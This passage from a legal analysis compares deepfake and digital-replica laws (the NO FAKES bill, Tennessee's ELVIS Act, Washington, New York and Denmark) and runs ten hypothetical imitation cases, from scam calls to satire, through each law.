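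Some of this is persuasive. But Bennett also says the bill is aimed at "commercial exploitation or performance replacement", and its text is much wider than that. The mayor doesn't have to show that the comedian made any money or that his song replaced a performance of hers. If the drafters limited liability for harmless, clearly fictional replicas to the two cases Bennett mentions, they would remove much of the overbreadth.

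Bigman thinks exemptions like these are probably enough to keep courts from striking down the new laws entirely, and that the main disputes will be over particular works. That seems right, and the bill's severability clause would preserve the rest of it if a court rejected one part. But even if the comedian won his case, he could still have to pay his own lawyer. Many states let judges dismiss weak lawsuits over public speech early, and often make the plaintiff pay the defendant's costs. Those procedures generally don't apply to federal claims, so Congress would have to write a similar one into the bill.

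### Election deepfake laws in court

More than half of the states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen (cited in The Washington Times, 2026). The laws are meant to protect voters, not the people imitated, but the lawsuits over them suggest how judges may treat other bans on realistic replicas.

#### California

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as a parody, in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and in September he signed two laws on election deepfakes. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, records that they sued minutes after the signing.

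One of the laws, AB 2839, restricted realistic fakes about candidates, election officials and voting equipment in the months around an election. It covered fakes reasonably likely to damage a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held the law unconstitutional. He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech on certain topics and penalised fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. Under strict scrutiny, a state must have a compelling reason for restricting speech and must choose the least restrictive way of doing so.

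Mendez accepted that California had a compelling reason, and mentioned the robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But he found that the state had not shown that narrower measures would fail. He suggested a law limited to false information about when, where and how to vote, or one that only candidates who had suffered real harm could use. The first law would cover a clip in which the mayor's cloned voice gives the wrong election date.

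AB 2839 allowed satire, but only with a label so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". He also found the law vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and offend other voters, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm her chances. When asked whether the Harris video broke the law, the state's lawyer took no position.

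Mendez's order protects only the people and organisations that sued. California appealed in September 2025, the challengers replied in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit has apparently not yet ruled.

The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez struck it down too. According to The Washington Times (2025), he relied on Section 230 rather than free speech. That federal statute shields platforms from many claims over their users' posts. The ruling doesn't threaten the NO FAKES bill, because the bill's drafters classed it as an intellectual property law, and Section 230 makes an exception for those.

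Several of Mendez's other objections don't apply to the bill either. The bill treats flattering and damaging replicas alike, doesn't require satirists to label anything, and doesn't let every viewer sue. But Mendez also noted that exceptions to free speech normally require proof of a tangible harm or a material benefit to the speaker. The bill requires neither, so in that respect it is broader than the law he rejected, which required probable harm.

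#### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Minnesota's law, passed in 2023, remains in force. It forbids spreading deepfakes meant to influence an election, either during the voting period or, as FindLaw explains, within 90 days of a party's nominating convention. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it in September 2024. In February 2026 a federal appeals court agreed that Franson could sue, according to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026). But it refused to suspend the law during the case because she had waited 16 months after its passage to ask, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported.

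X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, has had no more success. The judge put its constitutional claims on hold while the other appeal was pending, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she rejected its Section 230 claim because X had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The state's attorney general has since asked her to dismiss an amended complaint, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution, as Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reported in September. None of these rulings decides whether the law violates free speech.

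Challengers of Minnesota's separate ban on "nudification" tools have had more success. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban in October.

Federal judges rejected Hawaii's ban on election deepfakes in January 2026 and Montana's in September. Montana's law applied to deceptive AI content in the 60 days before an election. The case concerned leaflets showing three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, sent by a political committee run by a former state senator, Dan Bartel, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The day before the August hearing, the state's election regulator concluded that the leaflets were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints against them, according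 to Bartel's lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). Judge Susan Watters still ruled that the law violated the First Amendment, according to Hansen in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The case shows the practical weakness of relying on officials to recognise satire, because Bartel's committee had to hire lawyers and go to court before the regulator changed his mind.

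The NO FAKES bill would leave state laws on election-related digital replicas in place. A comedian could therefore qualify for the federal exclusion for satire and still be sued or prosecuted under a state law that has no such exclusion.

### How European courts balance the two rights

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in Article 8 and freedom of expression in Article 10, and neither automatically prevails. In two judgments of February 2012, the European Court of Human Rights set out what national judges should consider when the two conflict:

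- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person is, and what the publication is about
- how the person has behaved towards the media in the past
- how the publisher obtained the material, and whether it is true
- the content, form and consequences of the publication
- how severe the penalty is

In one of the two cases, Princess Caroline of Monaco lost a complaint about a photograph of her on a skiing holiday. The photograph accompanied an article about her father's illness and his family's behaviour during it, and the court accepted that this was a matter of general interest.

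Under the European approach, fame usually weakens a claim, because the public has more reason to discuss a head of state than a schoolteacher. Under American publicity law, fame often strengthens a claim, as it did in Bette Midler's case. The European approach is the better starting point for a general law on imitation, at least where the complaint is about privacy or dignity and not lost income.

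The European court has also protected very offensive satire. In 2007 it ruled against Austria for banning the exhibition of a painting that showed public figures in sexual poses. The artist had painted the bodies and pasted on newspaper photographs of the faces. The court reasoned that satire naturally exaggerates and provokes, and that nobody could take the painting for a record of real events. The NO FAKES bill's exclusions for satire and art would not cover a photorealistic version.

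Realism can count against a satirist in Europe too. In 2000 a German business magazine put the head of Deutsche Telekom's chairman, Ron Sommer, on another man's body, sitting on a crumbling company logo. Readers could see that the scene was a joke, but not that the magazine had also slightly stretched his face. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2005 that the satire did not excuse this hidden change, because people expect a photograph of a face to show what it really looks like. This distinction between inventions the audience is meant to notice and those it can't detect is useful for AI replicas.

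A European judge would probably allow the birthday party scene. Artists who perform for dictators are a matter of public debate, the singer is famous, and the audience knows that the film is fiction. The singer's case would be stronger if the director had circulated the scene alone as leaked footage. The director would be no more certain of the outcome before filming than under American balancing, but the last item on the European list lets the judge choose a remedy, such as ordering a caption or a small payment while leaving the film in cinemas. Under the NO FAKES bill, a studio that lost the argument about satire would owe at least $25,000, even if the scene had done the singer no harm.

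## Ten test cases under five laws

A clause that works well for a satirical film may be useless against a fraudulent phone call, so a drafter needs to test a whole law on several kinds of case. Programmers often write tests before they write the software, and a drafter can similarly list cases and decide how each should come out before she reads the text to see which words decide them. If she starts with the text, she will mostly think of the cases it was written for.

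These ten cases cover most of the disputes that a law on AI imitation has to settle:

1. A fraudster phones a woman in her grandson's cloned voice and begs for bail money.
2. A toothpaste company puts a film star's cloned face in an advertisement.
3. A fan sells a new pop song in a living singer's cloned voice, clearly labelled as an unauthorised AI imitation.
4. A software company clones a little-known voice actor and sells the voice as "Marcus".
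5. A company builds an AI assistant's voice from recordings of a consenting actress who naturally sounds like a film star.
6. The star turns down the same job, and the company tells the actress to imitate her.
7. A film shows a realistic replica of a politician, dead for five years, giving a speech he never gave.
8. A comedian posts a realistic, unlabelled clip of a transport minister promising that trains will leave early in order to arrive on time.
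9. A chatbot writes in a living novelist's style without using her name.
10. A bakery advertises with a computer-generated face that happens to look just like a stranger.

A sensible law would give the person imitated a claim over the scam call, the advertisement, the Marcus voice and the deliberate imitation of the star. It would leave alone the actress's natural voice, the film, the satire, the novelist's style and the bakery's accident. The labelled song is harder because it deceives nobody, but the singer never agreed to it.

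### Tennessee, Washington and Denmark

Tennessee's ELVIS Act has been in force since July 2024. *PHOTOS* (Tennessee Governor's Office, 2024) presented it as protection for songwriters, performers and other music professionals. In *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor’s Desk*, Rothman (2024) wrote that the state's publicity law had "long been driven by the ghost of Elvis". Both houses passed the bill unanimously.

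The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) is much broader than its publicity suggested. It gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. A person is liable for knowingly using any of these without consent in advertising or fundraising, for making someone's voice or likeness available to the public knowing they hadn't authorised it, or for supplying a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness.

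The act defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. This definition doesn't mention computers, so read literally, it covers an album by an Elvis tribute singer.

Washington's governor signed that state's law on 16 March 2026, according to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026), and it took effect in June. Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026) adds a "forged digital likeness" to the things that the state's personality rights law already protected. A digital picture or recording of an identifiable person counts as forged if it meets three conditions:

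- It has been made "indistinguishable" from a genuine one.
- It misrepresents the person's appearance, speech or conduct.
- It is likely to deceive a reasonable person into believing that it is genuine.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Washington law reaches. *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law*, a post on the law firm blog IP & Media Law Updates, calls it a general rule against deceptive AI impersonation that extends to non-commercial speech. Kalinowski, Bayard and Vallens (2026), in *Washington Becomes the Latest State to Expand Right of Publicity Protections*, describe it as a law about certain commercial contexts. The law's text supports the narrower reading. It forbids using a forged likeness on or in goods, in advertising, or to raise funds or solicit donations. The use needn't be for profit, so a charity's appeal can break the law, but someone who posts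 a humiliating fake of a neighbour for fun doesn't break it.

Denmark's law is not yet in force. In June 2025 a broad group of parties agreed to amend the Copyright Act, and the government published a draft in July. AEPO-ARTIS's unofficial translation, *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), gives the starting date as 31 March 2026, which a later draft changed to 1 July. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on 8 October 2026, and B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hopes it will take effect at the new year.

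Denmark's bill would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent. It would also protect foreigners, and the 2025 draft kept the protection in place for fifty years after a person's death. Satire, parody and political or social criticism would remain lawful unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

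The other two laws are the NO FAKES bill and New York's Civil Rights Law, which protects living people's voices and likenesses in advertising and trade and has separate rules for the dead.

### The results

In the table, "covered" means that the person imitated, or their heirs, would have a claim. Where one reading of a law is clearly stronger, the table gives it. The Danish column combines the 2025 draft with the government's account of the October bill.

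| Case | Tennessee | Washington | New York | Denmark (bill) | NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scam call | Unclear: "transmits" | Unclear: "solicitation of donations" | Not covered: no advertising or trade | Not covered: not shared with the public | Not covered: "public" |
| 2. Star in an advertisement | Covered: "advertising" | Covered: "advertising" | Covered: "advertising" | Covered: no consent | Covered: "digital replica" |
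| 3. Labelled song | Covered: "simulation" | Not covered: "likely to deceive" | Unclear: "trade" | Covered: no consent | Covered: a label is no defence |
| 4. "Marcus" | Covered: "readily identifiable" | Unclear: "likely to deceive" | Covered: "voice" | Covered: no consent | Covered: "readily identifiable" |
| 5. Natural soundalike | Unclear: "attributable" | Not covered: "likely to deceive" | Not covered: "voice" | Unclear: "imitation" | Unclear: whose voice it is |
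| 6. Deliberate soundalike | Covered: "simulation" | Not covered: "likely to deceive" | Not covered: "voice" | Covered: "imitation" | Covered: "readily identifiable" |
| 7. Dead politician | Not covered: "the individual's self" | Unclear: "film" | Not covered: not a "performer" | Unclear: "criticism" | Not covered: "biographical" |
| 8. Unlabelled satire | Unclear: "to the extent" | Not covered: no goods, advertising or appeal | Not covered: no advertising or trade | Unclear: "satire" | Unclear: "bona fide" |
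| 9. Writer's style | Not covered: no voice or likeness | Not covered: same | Not covered: same | Not covered: same | Not covered: same |
| 10. Accidental match | Not covered: "knowingly" | Unclear: no knowledge needed | Unclear: "portrait" | Unclear: "imitation" | Not covered: "purely coincidental" |

In the nine cases other than the labelled song, Tennessee, New York and the NO FAKES bill each give the sensible result in six, and Washington and Denmark each do so in four. These scores are a poor measure of a law's quality, because having no law at all would give the sensible result in the five cases that a law should leave alone. Four of New York's six sensible results are in cases its law doesn't cover.

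### The call, the song and Marcus

Under Tennessee law, liability for the scam call depends on grammar. A person is liable if he "publishes, performs, distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available to the public" someone's voice. A phone call transmits a voice, but not to the public. The grandson therefore has a claim if "to the public" modifies only "makes available", but not if it modifies the whole list. The NO FAKES Act avoids this ambiguity by also putting the word "public" at the start of its list.

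The grandson could also rely on Tennessee's ban on using a voice for fundraising, which applies to a message directed at any other person. But a judge might not count a plea for bail money as fundraising. Washington defines fund-raising as an organised activity by an organisation, company or public entity, which excludes a lone fraudster. Washington's law separately forbids the "solicitation of donations", which it doesn't define, and the fraudster could say he asked for a loan.

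Washington oddly leaves this open. Its definition of a forged likeness expressly includes audio "transmitted in real-time", which fits a live scam call well, but the legislature kept the old list of forbidden uses. In practice the grandmother can rely on fraud law, though few victims find the caller. A claim for the grandson would matter more if someone had used his voice to insult his employer, but in that case neither the fundraising clause nor the word "donations" would help him.

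The laws treat the song differently because they address different harms. The singer didn't consent, which is enough for liability in Tennessee, in Denmark and under the NO FAKES bill. Washington's new category requires deception, which a clear label prevents, but Kalinowski and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether a disclaimer is enough or what it would have to look like. A label in a description that nobody opens might not count.

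The singer could rely on the older word "voice" in the Washington law, which the law does not define. But Washington State Legislature's *Exemptions from use restrictions* exempts any "musical composition". Her lawyer could reply that a composition is the words and music, not the recording. A judge would probably not read the exemption so narrowly, because it also covers films and online programmes. In New York, the fan's sale of the song seems to be trade, but the courts there have often refused to treat creative works as trade.

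Marcus is a problem only under Washington's law, which applies only if a "reasonable person" is likely to be deceived and doesn't specify whether this person is the customer or the listener. The company's customers know they are buying a synthetic voice, so they aren't deceived. People who later hear Marcus read a podcast may well believe that a man recorded it.

Two other features of Washington's law would hurt the actor. Consent can be oral or implied, so the company could argue that he agreed by handing over his recordings. And when one use involves several people, they can't sue as a class, so a company that sold a library of a thousand cloned actors could argue that each must sue separately.

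### The two soundalikes

None of the five laws clearly distinguishes the actress who naturally sounds like the star from the one the company told to imitate her.

New York's and Washington's laws probably cover neither. New York's statute protects a person's "voice", which most naturally means her own voice, not a similar one. Lindsay Lohan's claim that a video game had used her voice failed when she could point only to a resemblance. Under Washington's law, users of an AI assistant don't believe that its answers are a genuine recording, because they know that nobody recorded them, even if they wrongly believe that the star lent her voice to the product.

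The other three laws very probably cover the deliberate imitation but leave the natural resemblance uncertain. Tennessee's act doesn't specify who has to attribute the voice to a particular person. The public may attribute the assistant's voice to the star, while the actress's friends attribute it to the actress. The actress is in a worse position under this act than under the NO FAKES bill, because its definition isn't limited to computer-made voices. If the star's argument succeeded, she could also object to audiobooks that the actress reads in person. The company would answer that it had permission from the only person whose voice it used, so it could not have known of any unauthorised use.

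Denmark's word "imitation" is the most promising of the deciding words, since in ordinary speech people don't imitate someone they have never thought of. Tennessee's "simulation" is promising for the same reason. But a court might look only at the result and call any close match an imitation. A drafter who wants the two cases to come out differently should mention whether the company chose or directed the actress in order to suggest the star, since only that fact separates them.

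### The politician, the minister and the bakery

The film about the dead politician is lawful in New York because the state's rule on replicas in films protects only a deceased "performer", which excludes a politician unless he used to be an actor. According to IP & Media Law Updates, the dead person must also have been domiciled in New York.

Tennessee's law and the NO FAKES bill exempt the film because it shows the politician as himself. Tennessee's exemption is slightly broader because the film-makers lose it only if they intended to create a false impression that the work was an authentic recording and succeeded. Under the bill, they lose it if the film creates that impression, even unintentionally.

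In Denmark the result may depend on whether the film is hostile. The reported exceptions cover satire, parody and criticism, but not biography or history. A film that invents a speech to expose the politician's cynicism is criticism and needs no consent, while a respectful film with an invented speech might need it. The Danish parliament could avoid this perverse result by adding biographical and historical works to the exceptions.

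Washington exempts films that use a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness". The legislature could have settled whether the exemption covers a "forged digital likeness" by adding those three words to the list, but it did not. If viewers took the speech for archive footage, the politician's family could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. Kalinowski and colleagues expect courts to extend it, since the law would otherwise raise serious constitutional concerns. IP & Media Law Updates gives a more pessimistic view, with the example of a New York film-maker facing a claim in Washington over an AI reconstruction of a dead Floridian, because the law applies wherever the person lived. The first view is more likely to prevail, because it is hard to believe legislators meant to remove a long-standing protection for films without mentioning it.

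The comedian's clip of the transport minister is safest in New York and Washington, because the comedian isn't using it to advertise, sell or collect anything. Tennessee exempts satire only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects it. Since some passengers may believe the clip, lawyers there would have to argue about whether it makes a false statement of fact. The NO FAKES bill exempts satire only if it is "bona fide".

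Denmark's condition on misinformation should not matter here, because a joke about trains could hardly endanger anyone seriously. But a judge would still have to accept that an unlabelled clip is satire. Stampe told the Ritzau news agency that the line would be hard to draw and that this would be up to the courts. She also described a video someone had made from her photograph, and said she found such videos very invasive even when they end with the word "satire". If judges shared that feeling, the exception would protect very little realistic satire.

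The bakery has good defences in Tennessee, where it is liable only if it acted knowingly, and under the NO FAKES bill, because the resemblance is coincidental and the stranger isn't publicly known. If she complained and the bakery kept using the picture, it might lose the defence in Tennessee but not under the bill.

Washington's law doesn't require knowledge. An infringer faces a $3,000 civil penalty and must also compensate the person for distress if the likeness is forged. The bakery's best argument is that a picture can't be "of" a woman its makers had never seen. In New York, too, a claimant can get a court order and ordinary damages without proving knowledge, so the bakery would have to argue that the face isn't her "portrait". A small business that bought a picture in good faith shouldn't need such arguments. The law could excuse it until someone tells it about the match.

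### Gaps that come from drafting around performers

If the toothpaste company had used a supermarket cashier's face, all five laws would still cover the advertisement. If the grandson were a famous singer, he would have no better claim over the scam call. So lack of fame is no longer the main obstacle under these laws, at least for the living. Ordinary people now lose mostly because the laws forbid only certain acts.

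Those acts come from the entertainment business. A performer usually suffers when someone publishes a song or film, or uses her face to sell something. A private citizen may suffer just as much from a phone call to her bank or a message to her manager. The NO FAKES bill and the Danish proposal cover making an imitation available to the public, an idea borrowed from copyright law, so they don't cover the phone call. New York's law covers advertising and trade, and Washington's covers goods, advertising and donations. Both suit a star who sells endorsements.

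Washington's law shows the mismatch most clearly. It compensates people for distress whether or not anyone profited, which suits private people like the dental receptionist, whose cloned voice has almost no market value. But the legislature attached this remedy, along with a general definition, to a list of commercial uses. A greeting on a practice's telephone line is not an advertisement, a product or an appeal for donations, so it falls outside that list unless it promotes a treatment.

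Performers have also shaped the rules about the dead. In Tennessee, heirs keep the exclusive right for ten years, and then lose it if they make no commercial use of it for two years. Selling an old recording or film counts as use, but a schoolteacher's family could rarely show such sales. Washington protects ordinary people for ten years after death and those with a commercially valuable identity for seventy-five. New York's film rule does not cover the schoolteacher. Of the five texts, only Denmark's 2025 draft gives everyone the same fixed term.

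Tennessee's law, like the NO FAKES bill, lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract. The voice actor behind Marcus probably works for many clients without an exclusive contract, so he would have to pay for his own lawsuit.

The laws also differ on when advertising media are liable, which matters to a claimant with little money. If the toothpaste company is abroad, the claimant may want to sue the website that ran the advertisement. Washington exempts the owners of advertising media unless the advertisement promotes the medium itself. Tennessee used to require proof that the owner knew the use was unauthorised, but since 2024 the claimant need only show that the owner reasonably should have known. This change helps the cashier as much as the star, but it also makes a local newspaper responsible for checking pictures it may have no good way to check.

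The Danish proposal handles performers better. The agreement published by the Danish Ministry of Culture in 2025 set out two protections, one for everyone's personal characteristics and another for performers' artistic performances. The drafters could therefore cover copied performances without making the general protection depend on anyone's profession. *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) sets out the clauses and compares them with a Dutch proposal.

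The problems with the Danish text have a different origin. Stampe's examples were two politicians, herself and Karsten Hønge, whom people had impersonated in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. A minister thinking of fake videos of her colleagues will naturally want a limit on satire, but she is less likely to think of someone making a respectful historical film.

### Which laws the NO FAKES bill would displace

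If Congress passed the NO FAKES bill, some of the state laws would no longer apply to some of these cases. Its preemption clause displaces state claims that protect a person's voice or visual likeness "in connection with a digital replica" in an "expressive work". The bill doesn't define "expressive work", but a film or a song surely qualifies and an ordinary toothpaste advertisement probably doesn't.

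The text that the U.S. Senate printed in June preserves state claims that existed on 2 January 2025 about digital replicas or tools for making them. It also preserves claims under state statutes specifically about sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever the date of the statute.

**Tennessee.** The ELVIS Act had been in force for six months on the cut-off date, so claims under it over replicas and tools would survive. A comedian with a good defence under the federal exclusion for satire would still have to consider Tennessee's narrower exclusion. The bill wouldn't affect the tribute singer's album either, because no computer generated his voice.

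**Washington.** The state's claim over a forged digital likeness dates from 2026, so the bill would displace it in expressive works. The dead politician's family could no longer use it against the film. But the bill would displace little of Washington's law, which mostly covers advertisements, merchandise and appeals for money. The state's older claims over a person's voice or likeness would survive to the extent that they already covered replicas.

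**New York.** The law on living people is much older than the cut-off and would survive, so the actor behind Marcus would keep his claim. The rules on dead performers are the difficult part, because New York rewrote them in December 2025. Suppose a film-maker casts a replica of a New York actor who died fifteen years ago as a fictional detective. A disclaimer in the credits states that his family didn't approve, and the family has let the federal right lapse. A judge could read the bill in three ways:

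- New York's statute existed on the cut-off date, so it survives as amended, and the family wins.
- Only the claim that existed on that date survives. The disclaimer was then a complete defence, so the film-maker wins, but the judge has to apply words that New York has repealed.
- The rewritten claim is a new one, so the bill displaces it, and the film-maker wins again.

The drafters could choose between these readings by adding "as later amended" or "in the form then in force". They have reason to choose soon, since about a dozen states besides Washington have updated their publicity laws for digital replicas, according to Kalinowski and colleagues, and legislatures often amend such laws again.

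**Denmark.** The clause concerns only American state law, so a Danish statute would be unaffected.

The cut-off may cause the most trouble for judge-made law, which has no date of enactment. Suppose a California court decides in 2028 that people can sue over imitations of their voices even if they aren't famous, and applies this to an unknown narrator whose cloned voice reads an audiobook, which is an expressive work. The publisher would say that no such claim existed in January 2025, when the *Midler* rule still required a widely known voice. The narrator would reply that the court had only explained what the right already meant. If the publisher won, the bill would have locked in the fame requirement for state claims over replicas in books, songs and films, and the narrator would have to rely on the federal right alone.
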